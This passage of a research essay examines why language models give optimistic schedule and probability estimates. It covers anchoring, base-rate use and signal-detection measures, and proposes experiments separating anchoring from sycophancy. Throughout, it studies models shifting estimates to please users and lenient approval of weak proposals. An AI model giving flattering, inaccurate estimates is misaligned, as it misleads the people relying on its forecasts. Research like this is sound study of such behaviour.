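Cho and Koshiyama also began GPT-5.4's instructions with a warning that AI systems often overestimate the probability of good outcomes, and asked the model to correct for this. The model's mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compared this drop with GPT-5.4's Skew of +10 and reported that the warning had removed only about a third of the bias.

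A mean and a Skew are different quantities, so this fraction has no clear meaning. If the mean covers the answers about success and failure equally, then

Skew = 2 × mean − 100

and a fall of 3.5 points in the mean is a fall of 7 points in Skew, which would be most of the +10. But a mean of 49.5 would also imply a starting Skew of −1, so it can't describe the same answers as the +10. If the mean covers only the questions about success, the effect on Skew depends on the answers about failure, which the paper does not give for this test.

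The model can also infer from the warning which way to move its estimates. A compliant model would lower them even if they had been accurate, just as the strict instructions in the test of research proposals reduced approvals of strong proposals along with weak ones. A useful control would be to warn GPT-5.4 about excessive pessimism. If its mean then rose by a similar amount, the model would probably be following the hint rather than correcting an error it had recognised.

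### How a date can pull an estimate

A founder who writes that she hopes to open by 1 May gives the model both a wish and a date, and the date alone can shift the estimate. Psychologists call a number's influence on a later estimate *anchoring*. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

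Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, found the same effect on durations. They asked 93 people to estimate how long they would take to judge 400 comparisons of two-digit numbers correctly, and paid them for both accurate estimates and fast work. Before estimating, one group said whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, another answered the same question about 20 minutes, and a control group was not asked. In the table, e is calculated from the medians.

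| Time mentioned | Median estimate | Median actual time | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 330 seconds | 683 seconds | −0.73 |
| None | 480 seconds | 705 seconds | −0.38 |
| 20 minutes | 890 seconds | 728 seconds | +0.20 |

The number changed people's estimates, but the groups took about the same time to do the task. Lorko and colleagues asked the question only once, yet the estimates still differed when people repeated the task. By the third round the median estimates were 420, 550 and 780 seconds, although the gap between the 3-minute group and the control group was no longer statistically significant.

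In the study by Lorko and colleagues, nobody had said they wanted a short or long time, though participants may have taken the number as a hint about the answer. The paper cites an earlier study by Thomas and Handley in which numbers irrelevant to the task also shifted estimates of duration.

Professional software developers are susceptible too. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, describe an earlier experiment in which a client admitted having no experience of software but guessed that a project would take about two months. The guess strongly affected the developers' estimates. In their own experiment, developers estimated how many lines of code an hour they had written on their last project, after a question that mentioned either 1 line or 200. A workshop on biases reduced the standardised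 difference between the two groups from 1.19 to 0.72, though the size of the reduction is uncertain because the workshop participants came partly from different companies. Developers who had just learned about anchoring were still affected by it, so a short warning may also leave a model's estimates biased.

The effect may be smaller when real work is at stake. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Aranda (2011) reviews a field experiment by Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad, who paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Some companies received misleading details, such as a client's unrealistically low cost expectations or a short development period. These details had much weaker effects than in laboratory studies, and the effects were often not statistically significant. An assistant that answers immediately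 from a short description is probably more like a participant in a laboratory study than a company preparing a bid, but this is a guess based on evidence about people.

Irrelevant numbers also shift models' judgements, an effect called anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied base and instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters. Within a model, low and high numbers acted largely through the same internal pathways, which a preference for good news would not easily explain. The important pathways overlapped less reliably between a base model and its tuned version, so post-training may change how anchoring works.

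*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) adapts the United Nations question for language models and repeats it with other pairs of numbers, always 55 points apart. This is a sensible precaution, because a model may have been trained on text about the original pair, 10 and 65. Neither study tested calendar dates.

### When the user's view is evidence

A user's stated opinion raises a different problem, because it can be a good reason to change an estimate. If the founder believes she can open by May, she may know something about her builder that she hasn't mentioned. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from pleasing by asking for probabilities in three versions of each question. One included no opinion, another included a named person's belief that an outcome would occur, and the third attributed the same belief to the user. The questions were about how conversations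 such as negotiations would end, and about whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

Atwell and colleagues measured shifts in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For GPT-4o-mini, including a named person's opinion added 0.323, and attributing that opinion to the user instead added a further 0.075. These shifts would raise a starting probability of 50% to 58% and then to 60%. Without the named person as a comparison, the whole ten-point rise would have looked like sycophancy.

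In Llama 3.2 3B, attributing an opinion to a named person lowered the log-odds by 0.079, and attributing it to the user instead raised them by 0.624. A probability that started at 50% would fall to 48% and then rise to 63%, so nearly all of the effect in this model depended on the opinion being the user's.

All six models that Atwell and colleagues tested before any retraining moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was someone else's. This difference may understate sycophancy, since mentioning only one outside opinion can suggest that the user shares it. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference is slightly less than two percentage points from a starting probability of 50%. Cho and Koshiyama treated shifts under two points as near zero, so they could have dismissed an effect of this size. However, Atwell and colleagues tested responses to users' beliefs,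 which carry more information than their hopes.

### Five versions of one request

A cleaner test of schedule estimates would describe the same clinic each time and change only a sentence about the date or the person asking. For example, the lease could start on 1 January 2027 in every version, and the user would ask for the date by which the clinic has a 50% chance of being open.

| Version | Added information | Effect of the date alone | Effect of a wish to please |
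|---|---|---|---|
| No date | None | None | None from a stated wish |
| Hoped-for date | The founder hopes to open by 1 May 2027 | Earlier | Earlier than with 1 May as a random date |
| Feared date | The founder dreads opening as late as 1 September 2028 | Later | Earlier than with 1 September as a random date |
| Random date | A random generator produced 1 May 2027 or, in a separate run, 1 September 2028 | Earlier or later | None |
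| Gain from a late finish | The user is the building's caretaker, whose paid contract ends when the clinic opens | None | Later |

The request should state that the budget, the staff and the services offered will stay the same. Otherwise the model may treat the hoped-for date as a requirement and assume a smaller clinic or extra spending on faster building work. Aranda (2005), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, notes that people also use "estimate" to mean a plan that fits a fixed amount of time. An earlier date would be a reasonable answer if the model took the request to be for such a plan. The version with no date should also leave out example durations like those in *BRIDGE*, because they could act as anchors.

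Giving the model a random date separates the effect of seeing a date from the effect of the founder's hope, like the random pick that Yao and colleagues used in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model estimates ten months when given no date, eight when given 1 May as a random date, and six when told the founder hopes for 1 May. The total shift is ln(6/10), or −0.51. The date accounts for ln(8/10), or −0.22, and the hope for ln(6/8), or −0.29. Without the random date, an experimenter would attribute the whole shift to the wish to please.

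The hope could still have a larger effect than the random date because it is weak evidence that May is feasible. The feared date helps to distinguish this effect from a tendency to please. If the founder dreads a twenty-month wait, she may know of a problem, so a model that treated her fear as evidence would give a later date, while one that shifted its estimates to reassure her would give an earlier one. If the model estimates twelve months when the prompt mentions the random September date and nine when it mentions the feared one, the difference in log estimates is ln(9/12), or −0.29, in the direction of reassurance.

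The caretaker's request contains no date that could anchor the estimate, but it changes both who is asking and what that person wants. A model may have learned from its training text that onlookers expect projects to take longer than planners do, and answer the caretaker accordingly. The experiment should therefore include a second caretaker who has the same job but receives a bonus when the clinic opens. If the model gives a later date to the caretaker with the expiring contract than to the one with the bonus, the difference in their interests is the likely reason.

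A model's answers to the same request vary, so researchers would need to test many projects, repeat each request, and try several early and late hoped-for dates. If the effect of a stated hope on the logarithm of the estimated duration had a standard deviation of 0.3 across projects, 100 projects would give the average effect a 95% interval of about ±0.06, or roughly 6% of the estimated duration. A much smaller experiment could find no clear effect even if hopes shortened estimates by several weeks.

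### What each pattern would show

A model is probably sycophantic toward stated wishes if it gives earlier estimates both for hoped-for dates and for feared dates than when the same dates are presented as random, and later estimates for the caretaker who gains from delay. Base models can be sycophantic too, so researchers would have to run the five versions on checkpoints from before and after preference training to see whether the training made the estimates shift more with users' wishes.

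The size of the effect also matters. If a clinic takes twelve months and the model estimates six when the founder gives a date as her hope, e is −0.69. If the model would have estimated 6.3 months with the same date labelled random, the hope accounts for only ln(6/6.3), or −0.05, of that error. The model would be sycophantic, but removing the sycophancy would lengthen its estimate by only about nine days.

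If the estimates follow the dates equally whether the user hopes for them, fears them or calls them random, anchoring alone can explain the shifts. The founder could then get a better estimate by asking before she mentions her own date. In *About time* (Dodd, 2025), Maroš Servátka, one of Lorko's co-authors, similarly advises human planners to start with a blank canvas. If instead a hoped-for date makes the estimate earlier than the same date does when called random, and a feared date makes it later, the model is probably treating the founder's dates as better evidence than random ones.

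For models that write out their reasoning, researchers could also look for the point at which the answer changes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues its reasoning many times from just before a sentence and from just after it. A large difference between the resulting answers shows that the sentence affected the answer. In one example, the model's reasoning initially favoured the correct answer, then referred to the user's emotional circumstances before agreeing with the user's wrong answer. In a schedule, the equivalent might be a sentence about how much the May opening means to the founder, after which the model drops the wait for registration from the plan.

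If none of the changes moves the estimate, and the experiment was large enough to detect a modest shift, sycophancy toward stated wishes is unlikely to explain the optimism. A general lean toward pleasing answers could still explain all of it. Suppose this lean shortens every estimate to 70% of what it would otherwise be. The comparison between a hoped-for and a random date is then

ln(0.7 × hoped-for estimate / 0.7 × random estimate)

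and the 0.7 cancels. Even the version with no date may invite a favourable answer, because the user is asking for help with a plan. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes a related point about policy advice, where the request itself signals that the user expects proposals, and a model may claim more than the evidence supports in order to provide them. The founder doesn't have to mention May for an assistant to treat her request as coming from someone who wants to hear that the clinic can open soon.

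## Whether supplying base rates corrects the estimate

A founder can tell the assistant how long comparable clinics took to open. If the assistant estimated four months only because it didn't know that those clinics took twelve, its estimate should move most of the way to twelve once it has the figure. Planners have corrected human estimates with base rates for decades. In published tests, models repeat a rate they are given and do textbook arithmetic with it almost perfectly. There is much less evidence that base rates improve their forecasts, and none of it concerns schedules.

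### Repeating a stated rate

Cho and Koshiyama's benchmark includes 15 control questions whose text determines the answer. Some state a rate, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants or that an investor backs 10% of startups. Others concern dice, coins and cards. All the models gave the correct value, and Skew was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models distort probabilities they have to construct, but not those they can retrieve.

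The control tests copying better than it tests forecasting. The instructions were to use only the information in the scenario and to consider any statistics in it. A model given the figure "25%" can therefore follow them by answering 25 for admission and 75 for rejection, without predicting anything.

A forecaster would also consider the details of the case. Suppose 30% of comparable clinics open on time, and the founder already has a signed contract with a builder, as did 60% of the punctual clinics and 30% of the late ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of opening on time by the ratio of those two shares:

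(0.3/0.7) × (0.6/0.3) = 0.86

The chance of opening on time is therefore 46%. A model that answers 30% has copied the rate, and one that answers 60% has ignored it. The control questions contain no detail like the contract, so a model that can only copy the rate would score as well on them as one that would answer 46% here.

Cho and Koshiyama also describe a graded version of the test, which runs from no base rate, through hints such as "most applicants are rejected", to an exact figure. They give no results for the hints. They call the control and the main test a gradient, but these are only its two ends, and they use different scenarios as well as different information.

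The same benchmark also adds evidence step by step, so that the probability should keep moving in one direction. In English, five models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. A founder who gives a vague hint, such as "approvals can be slow", may therefore get a less predictable correction than one who gives a number.

### Base-rate neglect

People tend to give base rates too little weight when they also have details about a case, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested language models for it with 20 new scenarios about imperfect tests. If a test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, a positive result multiplies the odds by nine, so the correct probability is 8% when the base rate is 1%, 50% when it is 10%, and 79% when it is 30%.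 A model that ignored the base rate would give the same answer each time.

Jhang measured base-rate neglect as the slope of the log-odds of the answers against the log-odds of the base rates. The correct slope is 1, and complete neglect gives 0. Jhang tested six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When the models gave a single answer, slopes were close to 1 and errors were small, so current models evidently don't neglect a base rate that appears in a tidy table beside the other numbers they need.

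Two smaller or older models did worse when the same kind of information was in a story. GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by 10.9 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-8B's by 29.9. Telling GPT-4o-mini to focus on the updated probability reduced its error to 6.4 points. Each average covers only four problems, so the results are at most weak evidence that prose makes the task harder.

In a later experiment, Jhang counted how often an answer repeated one of the percentages in the problem. Asking for answers on a shorter scale made this much rarer but increased the error. So a model that doesn't repeat the supplied figure may still have used it poorly.

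Predicting when a clinic will open is harder than any of these problems. Even if the founder tells the model how long clinics usually take to open, she can't say how much a signed contract or an inexperienced manager should change that figure, so the model has to estimate the adjustment.

General advice about biases may not help either. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two other older models on questions about several errors of judgement, including base-rate neglect, anchoring and sunk costs. Prompts meant to reduce these biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%, but this figure combines all the errors, so it doesn't measure base-rate neglect alone. In a separate experiment, one of the debiasing prompts included the warning that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance". That is sensible advice about a single vivid example,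 but a planner who followed it would also ignore the record of comparable clinics.

### Asking for the base rate first

Forecasting researchers have usually asked models to find a base rate themselves instead of supplying one. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request on 100 questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, they asked the model how often similar events had happened and told it to start from that frequency and adjust it for the case.

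The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. Asking for the base rate first improved the score by 0.011, and asking the model to consider several reference classes improved it by 0.004. Neither gain was statistically significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made forecasts clearly worse, by 0.030.

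These results give a founder little reason to expect that telling a model to "think about similar clinics first" will correct a schedule. They are weaker evidence on whether supplying a rate helps, because a model that has to come up with its own rate may start from a bad one. The average forecast fell from 45.3% under the plain request to 42.8% when the base rate came first. That isn't evidence of reduced optimism, since many of the questions, such as whether one day would be warmer than another, have no favourable answer.

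All four models date from 2024, but designers of forecasting systems still give this advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes a prompt with the instruction to establish the base rate before looking at the specifics. The stated reason is that a vivid but unrepresentative story might otherwise dominate.

An experiment on a different question gives more direct evidence that stating a rate can change the answer that follows. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told the model about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, one of whom had recently performed surgery. They asked for the probability that this person was the doctor. Before or after that question, in the same conversation, they asked what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

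The models almost always answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery, so by their own figures, the person who performed surgery had to be the doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this a probability of 100% in all 210 conversations where it had already stated those figures. Where it had not, its median answer was 95%. A model can thus have a figure available but apply it fully only after stating it. The unused-knowledge explanation predicts the same for schedules.

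The gap between 95% and 100% is small, though, and the problem is easy. Vitali and Banaji describe the models' answers as nearly Bayesian, but the models could reach the correct answer without using a base rate. If no nurse performs surgery, that answer is 100% whatever the initial chance that the man or the woman was the doctor.

### Looking up similar cases

An assistant with a search tool could look for comparable projects itself. In the nearest published test, Ho and colleagues gave research proposals to ScholarEval, which retrieves related papers before it scores an idea. With a pass mark between 5 and 7, ScholarEval approved nearly every proposal. A pass mark of 8 gave the best balance, but the system still approved 65.7% of the weak proposals and 73.3% of the strong ones.

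ScholarEval scored higher on macro F1, a combined measure of accuracy on weak and strong proposals, with 53.7 against 48.8 for the ordinary prompt and 43.8 for the strict one on the same proposals. But its approval rates for strong and weak proposals differed by less than eight percentage points, a gap that would be of little use to someone deciding which studies to fund.

Ignorance may still play a part in the approvals. Published papers are a selective record, so searching them doesn't show how often studies with a similar design fail. ScholarEval supplied relevant text but no base rate. A founder's assistant would have the same problem if its search returned twenty articles about clinics that opened successfully.

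Lee also proposes repeating the clinical-trial forecasts described earlier under five conditions that vary the records in the prompt. The last column of the table, which is not part of Lee's proposal, gives the success rate a model would infer if it only counted the records.

| Condition | Records in the prompt | Success rate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | Related successful trials | 100% |
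| C | Related failed trials | 0% |
| D | Both kinds | Depends on the mix |
| E | Both kinds, with the causes of failure classified | Depends on the mix |

Nobody has run the experiment yet, but Lee expects B to give worse predictions than A, D to give better ones than C, and E to give the best. The causes in E would fall into three categories: faulty methods, sound experiments that found no effect, and unclear cases. Lee would also vary the number of failure records from 10 to 200.

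As the last column shows, B and C in effect supply false base rates. If forecasts rose in B and fell in C, the models might have learned from the records, or they might just have followed the proportion of successes in them. Condition D has a related problem because the researchers choose the mix. Equal numbers of successes and failures would imply a 50% success rate, whatever the true rate for that kind of trial. The records in D should therefore be a random sample of comparable trials. Lee's main measure, the area under the ROC curve, would also have to be replaced because it doesn't change when a uniform optimistic bias is removed.

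### Why a successful correction proves little

Suppose the founder writes that comparable clinics took a median of twelve months, and the assistant changes its estimate from four months to twelve. The model may not have known the figure, or it may have known it and only needed a reminder.

A third possibility is that the model responded to what the message implies about the founder. Someone who mentions other clinics' records probably wants a realistic answer, and won't be pleased by a four-month schedule that contradicts her own figure. A model trained to please would give her an estimate of twelve months for much the same reason that it gave a less careful founder an estimate of four months.

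All three explanations for optimistic estimates can therefore account for the correction. An estimate that stayed at four months would be more informative, because it would show that the model did not use the base rate it was given. But even that result would count against only one explanation, so the test is a poor way to choose among the three.

### Four versions of the request

A better test would compare the estimates from four versions, or *arms*, of the same request. Each would describe the same clinic and ask how long after the lease is signed the clinic will have a 50% chance of being open.

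| Arm | What the researchers add |
|---|---|
| No rate | Nothing |
| Own rate first | A question about how long comparable clinics took, which the model answers before it estimates |
| True rate | "A survey of 60 comparable clinics found a median of 12 months from lease to first patient." |
| False rate | The same sentence with a median of 6 months or, in a separate run, 24 months |

The true and false rates need the same wording, source and sample size, so that the model can judge which one to trust only by the number. The false rates here are half and double the true one, so they are equally far from it on a log scale. Using both also guards against a misleading result, because a model that already expected about 24 months would seem to follow a supplied rate of 24 months even if it ignored the sentence.

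Researchers should ask for the model's own base rate with a plain factual question about how long past clinics took, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the founder's project. If the answer is twelve months there but four in the founder's conversation, the model has the figure, and something about her request shortens the estimate.

The influence of the false rates can be measured with a version of the index that Jhang used for anchoring:

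index = ln(estimate when told 24 / estimate when told 6) / ln(24/6)

An index of 0 means that the supplied rate had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates changed in proportion to it. For example, if a model estimates 10 months when the supplied rate is 6 months and 14 months when it is 24 months, the index is ln(14/10)/ln(24/6), or 0.24.

### What each pattern would mean

The table shows hypothetical estimates, in months, from four kinds of model for a clinic whose true median is 12 months. All four start with the same optimistic estimate.

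| Model | No rate | Own rate | Estimate after own rate | Told 6 | Told 12 | Told 24 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the figure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Has the figure but doesn't apply it unasked | 4 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 0.24 |
| Has the figure but defers to the user's | 4 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Shortens every figure by a third | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1 |

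Three of the four models answer twelve months when told the true rate, so that arm doesn't distinguish between them. The arm in which each model first gives its own rate identifies the one that lacks the figure. Giving a model a false rate shows whether it checks what the user says against what it has learned.

A model that follows the false rate as readily as the true one isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it knows nothing about clinics, a survey of 60 of them is the best evidence it has. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested how mentioning a number before a question affected the answers of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The median effect on general-knowledge questions was exactly zero. For questions about invented quantities, the index of this effect was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less returned the number it had seen. The paper calls this arguably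 rational, because the number was the only information available.

If clinics are like the invented quantities for a model, an index near 1 supports the missing-knowledge explanation. It also means that the model corrected its estimate in the true-rate arm by copying the rate it was given, as in the control questions about admissions and dice. The founder's estimate would then be only as good as the figure she brought. If she took a figure of six months from a builder's brochure, the assistant would repeat it.

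Following the false rate is harder to excuse in a model that gives the right rate when asked. The model may be deferring to the founder or failing to compare her figure with its own, which would be another case of unused knowledge. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by giving the model the true rate along with a sentence in which the founder says she hopes the survey is wrong. Her hope provides almost no information about clinics, so if the estimate falls from twelve months back toward four, the model was responding more to her attitude than to the survey.

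Some models follow a number even when told it is random. Jhang gave models the same figures, labelled either as output from an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. With the random label, the index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B. Qwen3-8B would probably follow a false survey too, but that would reveal little about how it treats evidence. The four-arm test therefore needs the same control as the test of stated hopes, a run in which the 6 and 24 months are labelled as random.

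The model in the last row estimates eight months, although its answer includes the twelve-month figure for comparable clinics. That could be a reasonable estimate for one clinic if its founder seems faster than most, but not for every clinic in the survey, because half of them took at least as long as the median. Researchers should therefore average the results over a random sample of comparable projects. If the estimates are still a third too short on average, the model has an optimistic bias that accurate information doesn't remove. Preference training or imitation of human planners could have produced this bias, and only a comparison of checkpoints would show which.

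The average error alone would not show whether the model is forecasting or copying the base rate. If the clinics in the sample took twelve months on average, a model that answers twelve months for every clinic has no average error, but its answers don't reflect any differences between the clinics. A good forecaster would estimate nine months for some and sixteen for others, and the clinics with longer estimates would tend to take longer.

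Asking for a realistic date without giving any figure would be a useful fifth arm. If that request alone moves the estimate from four months to about twelve, the model didn't need the survey. But it might be tripling every estimate, so the researchers should also include projects that usually finish on schedule. If it triples those estimates too, it is responding to the tone of the request rather than using knowledge of particular delays.

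### Choosing the reference class

An accurate base rate can still give a poor estimate if it comes from the wrong projects. In 1876 the logician John Venn observed that any single thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and the chance of an outcome can differ in each. The founder's clinic is a new healthcare business, a small building project and a first application to a regulator. Suppose practices that took over existing clinics opened after a median of five months, small new clinics after twelve and purpose-built surgeries after thirty. Even if all three figures are accurate, using five months for the founder's clinic gives an e of −0.88, and using thirty gives +0.92.

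A narrower class doesn't always help, because it contains fewer cases. Suppose past clinics took a median of twelve months to open, and the logarithms of their opening times have a standard deviation of 0.5, a fairly wide spread. With 200 clinics, the 95% interval for the true median runs from about 11 to 13 months. With eight clinics, it runs from about 8 to 19 months.

Old records are a particular problem in England because clinics that opened before the 2026 rule on building-control certificates could overlap building work and registration. A schedule based on how long those clinics took to open would be too short for the founder, even if they resembled her clinic in every other way.

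Surveys can also be too favourable because they leave out clinics that never opened. If a fifth of founders give up, half of all planned clinics will have opened only once 62.5% of the clinics that will ever open have done so. With the same spread of opening times, the median rises from twelve months among clinics that opened to about fourteen months for a founder who doesn't yet know whether her clinic will open.

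A model can also overestimate the time when the base rate is sound. The twelve months already include the wait for registration, but after a prompt that mentions delays, an assistant might add another four months for it and answer sixteen, which gives an e of +0.29. The rate's start and end points also matter, because a median measured from the application to the regulator's decision covers only part of the project.

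In the four-arm test, researchers can avoid most of these problems by drawing the clinics at random from the class the rate came from. They should also record which class the model uses when it gives its own rate. A model that answers five months may be using accurate figures for the wrong class, takeovers of existing clinics, which is a different fault from having no figures.

The false-rate arm would be more realistic if it used a true base rate from an unsuitable reference class. For example, the founder might correctly mention that purpose-built surgeries took a median of thirty months. A model that answers thirty months has copied the number, while one that explains why her clinic should take less time and estimates about twelve months has used knowledge that wasn't in the prompt.

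## Whether the error is a uniform shift or gathers where delays go unrecorded

An assistant might estimate four months for a clinic project that takes twelve, either because it shortens every schedule it writes or because it leaves out waits that few people write about. One schedule can't show which, but a large set of schedules might. A wish to please should shorten most estimates by a similar factor, whether the project is a clinic or a staff handbook. Missing knowledge of delays should barely affect the handbook estimate, and should cause the largest errors for projects that consist largely of waiting and leave few public records.

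Neither a uniform shift nor errors concentrated where delays go unrecorded would show whether the cause is a wish to please or missing knowledge. By the formula for preference training, a reward for short estimates moves a model most when it is already unsure, and raters are least likely to reject a short schedule for a kind of project they don't know. A wish to please could therefore also cause the largest errors where few delays are recorded. A uniform shift could come from the training text, if the model copies planners who underestimate everything.

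### Discrimination and leniency

A judge who approves too many weak plans may be unable to tell them from strong ones, or may see the difference but apply a low standard. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures these two faults separately. It assumes that each plan makes an impression of some strength on the judge, who approves the plan if the impression exceeds a threshold. Strong plans make stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the usual formulas:

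d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of strong plans that the judge approves, and F is the share of weak ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average strong plan and the average weak one, measured in units of the spread within each group. A d′ of zero means the judge can't tell strong plans from weak ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a negative c means the judge is lenient.

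In Ho and colleagues' test of research proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 97.2% of the strong proposals and 71.8% of the weak ones. The z values are 1.91 and 0.58, so d′ is 1.33 and c is −1.24. Opus could distinguish the two groups to some extent, but its threshold for approval was very lenient.

Ho and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to choose "low" unless a proposal clearly demonstrated rigorous methods, and to prefer "low" if information was incomplete. Opus then approved 66.4% of the strong proposals and 27.8% of the weak ones, which gives a d′ of 1.01 and a c of 0.08. The stricter prompt moved the threshold almost to the midpoint but did not improve discrimination. It removed about 200 false approvals but added nearly as many false rejections, so Opus's total errors on the 1,099 proposals fell only from about 347 to about 343.

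Opus's macro F1, the measure Ho and colleagues use, rose from 60.2 to 69.1. Macro F1 gives the strong and weak proposals equal weight, so it can rise when a model balances its errors between the two groups, even if its judgement is no better. With its original d′ of 1.33 and a neutral threshold, Opus would have done better still, approving about 75% of the strong proposals and 25% of the weak ones.

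The table shows six of the 12 models, with results under the ordinary prompt before each arrow and under the strict prompt after it. The last two columns are calculated from the approval rates using the formulas.

| Model | Strong approved (%) | Weak approved (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 → 66.4 | 71.8 → 27.8 | 1.33 → 1.01 | −1.24 → 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8 → 18.8 | 62.8 → 5.6 | 1.30 → 0.70 | −0.98 → 1.24 |
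| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1 → 60.4 | 80.3 → 23.6 | 1.22 → 0.98 | −1.46 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 → 0.0 | 35.4 → 0.0 | 1.04 → undefined | −0.14 → undefined |
| Llama 3.3 | 99.4 → 76.1 | 98.0 → 60.7 | 0.46 → 0.44 | −2.28 → −0.49 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.6 → 47.0 | 86.2 → 49.7 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −1.05 → 0.04 |

Across all 12 models, the strict prompt reduced the average approval rate from 74.0% to 19.9% for weak proposals and from 91.8% to 36.2% for strong ones. For the ten models that still approved a reasonable number of proposals, the average d′ fell from 0.85 to 0.64, while the average c rose from −1.38 to 0.51. None of the ten gained more than about 0.05 in d′.

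The other two models rejected nearly everything. GPT-5.4 approved no proposals, and GPT-5.4-mini approved one of the 641 strong ones. The formulas don't work for a rate of zero because z(0) is minus infinity. A standard correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses in its analysis of refusals, adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of proposals in each group. With it, d′ is −0.10 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.4-mini. The first figure is negative only because the benchmark has more strong proposals than weak ones, and a single approval accounts for the whole gap between the models. Rates this close to zero give almost no information about discrimination, and GPT-5.4 could tell the groups apart fairly well with the ordinary prompt.

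Flaws that the conference's reviewers missed probably explain few of the rejections under the strict prompt. Ho and colleagues checked this by looking only at strong proposals from papers that the conference had chosen for talks or other distinctions. The models rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all strong proposals.

The fall in d′ does not prove that strictness made the models' judgement worse, because the formulas assume, perhaps wrongly, that impressions vary equally within the two groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that this assumption failed for all three models in a study of 168,000 factual judgements. If Opus's impressions of weak proposals varied about 1.28 times as much as its impressions of strong ones, a change of threshold alone would lower d′ from 1.33 to 1.01.

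### Why leniency fits either explanation

A judge who wants to minimise the cost of mistakes should consider how common strong proposals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the signal-detection model, the best threshold satisfies

exp(d′ × c) = (share weak / share strong) × (cost of a false approval / cost of a false rejection)

For Opus with the ordinary prompt, the left side is exp(1.33 × −1.24), or 0.19. If both mistakes are equally bad, that is the right threshold for a collection in which 84% of proposals are strong. In Fanelli's sample, 84% of papers reported support for their hypotheses. A positive result is different from a sound method, and the match may be chance, but the threshold is about what one would expect from a model that had learned from a favourable record.

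A judge who knows that only 58% of these proposals are strong would also use this threshold if they considered a false rejection 3.8 times as bad as a false approval. Preference training could produce that weighting if raters dislike discouraging answers. Approval rates would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a lenient threshold whether the cause is a wish to please or favourable training text.

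The wording of the prompt may also contribute. The ordinary prompt describes "low" proposals as having faults such as vague hypotheses, missing controls or fundamental flaws, and "high" ones as clear and rigorous. Many real proposals fall between the two. One proposal claimed that it would be efficient to train a speech system on sound and video but run it on only one of them. GPT-5.4 flagged the lack of any efficiency measure and too few tests of the new component, but still chose "high" because it found no fundamental flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged the missing measurements, but suggested that the plan might cover them implicitly.

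Ho and colleagues suggest that some false approvals occur because models give too little weight to weaknesses they have already identified. That would be a failure to use knowledge, but their evidence is only a few selected examples.

Low sensitivity (d′) is harder to attribute to a wish to please. A simple tendency to say yes makes a model approve more proposals, both strong and weak, which changes the response criterion (c) but not d′. A low d′ therefore suggests that the model either lacks the judgement to recognise subtle flaws or fails to apply it.

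*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example of judgement that a model has but doesn't apply. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' d′, a measure of how well they separated the two kinds, by 0.34 on average across model families. But when models judged whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong despite having the information.

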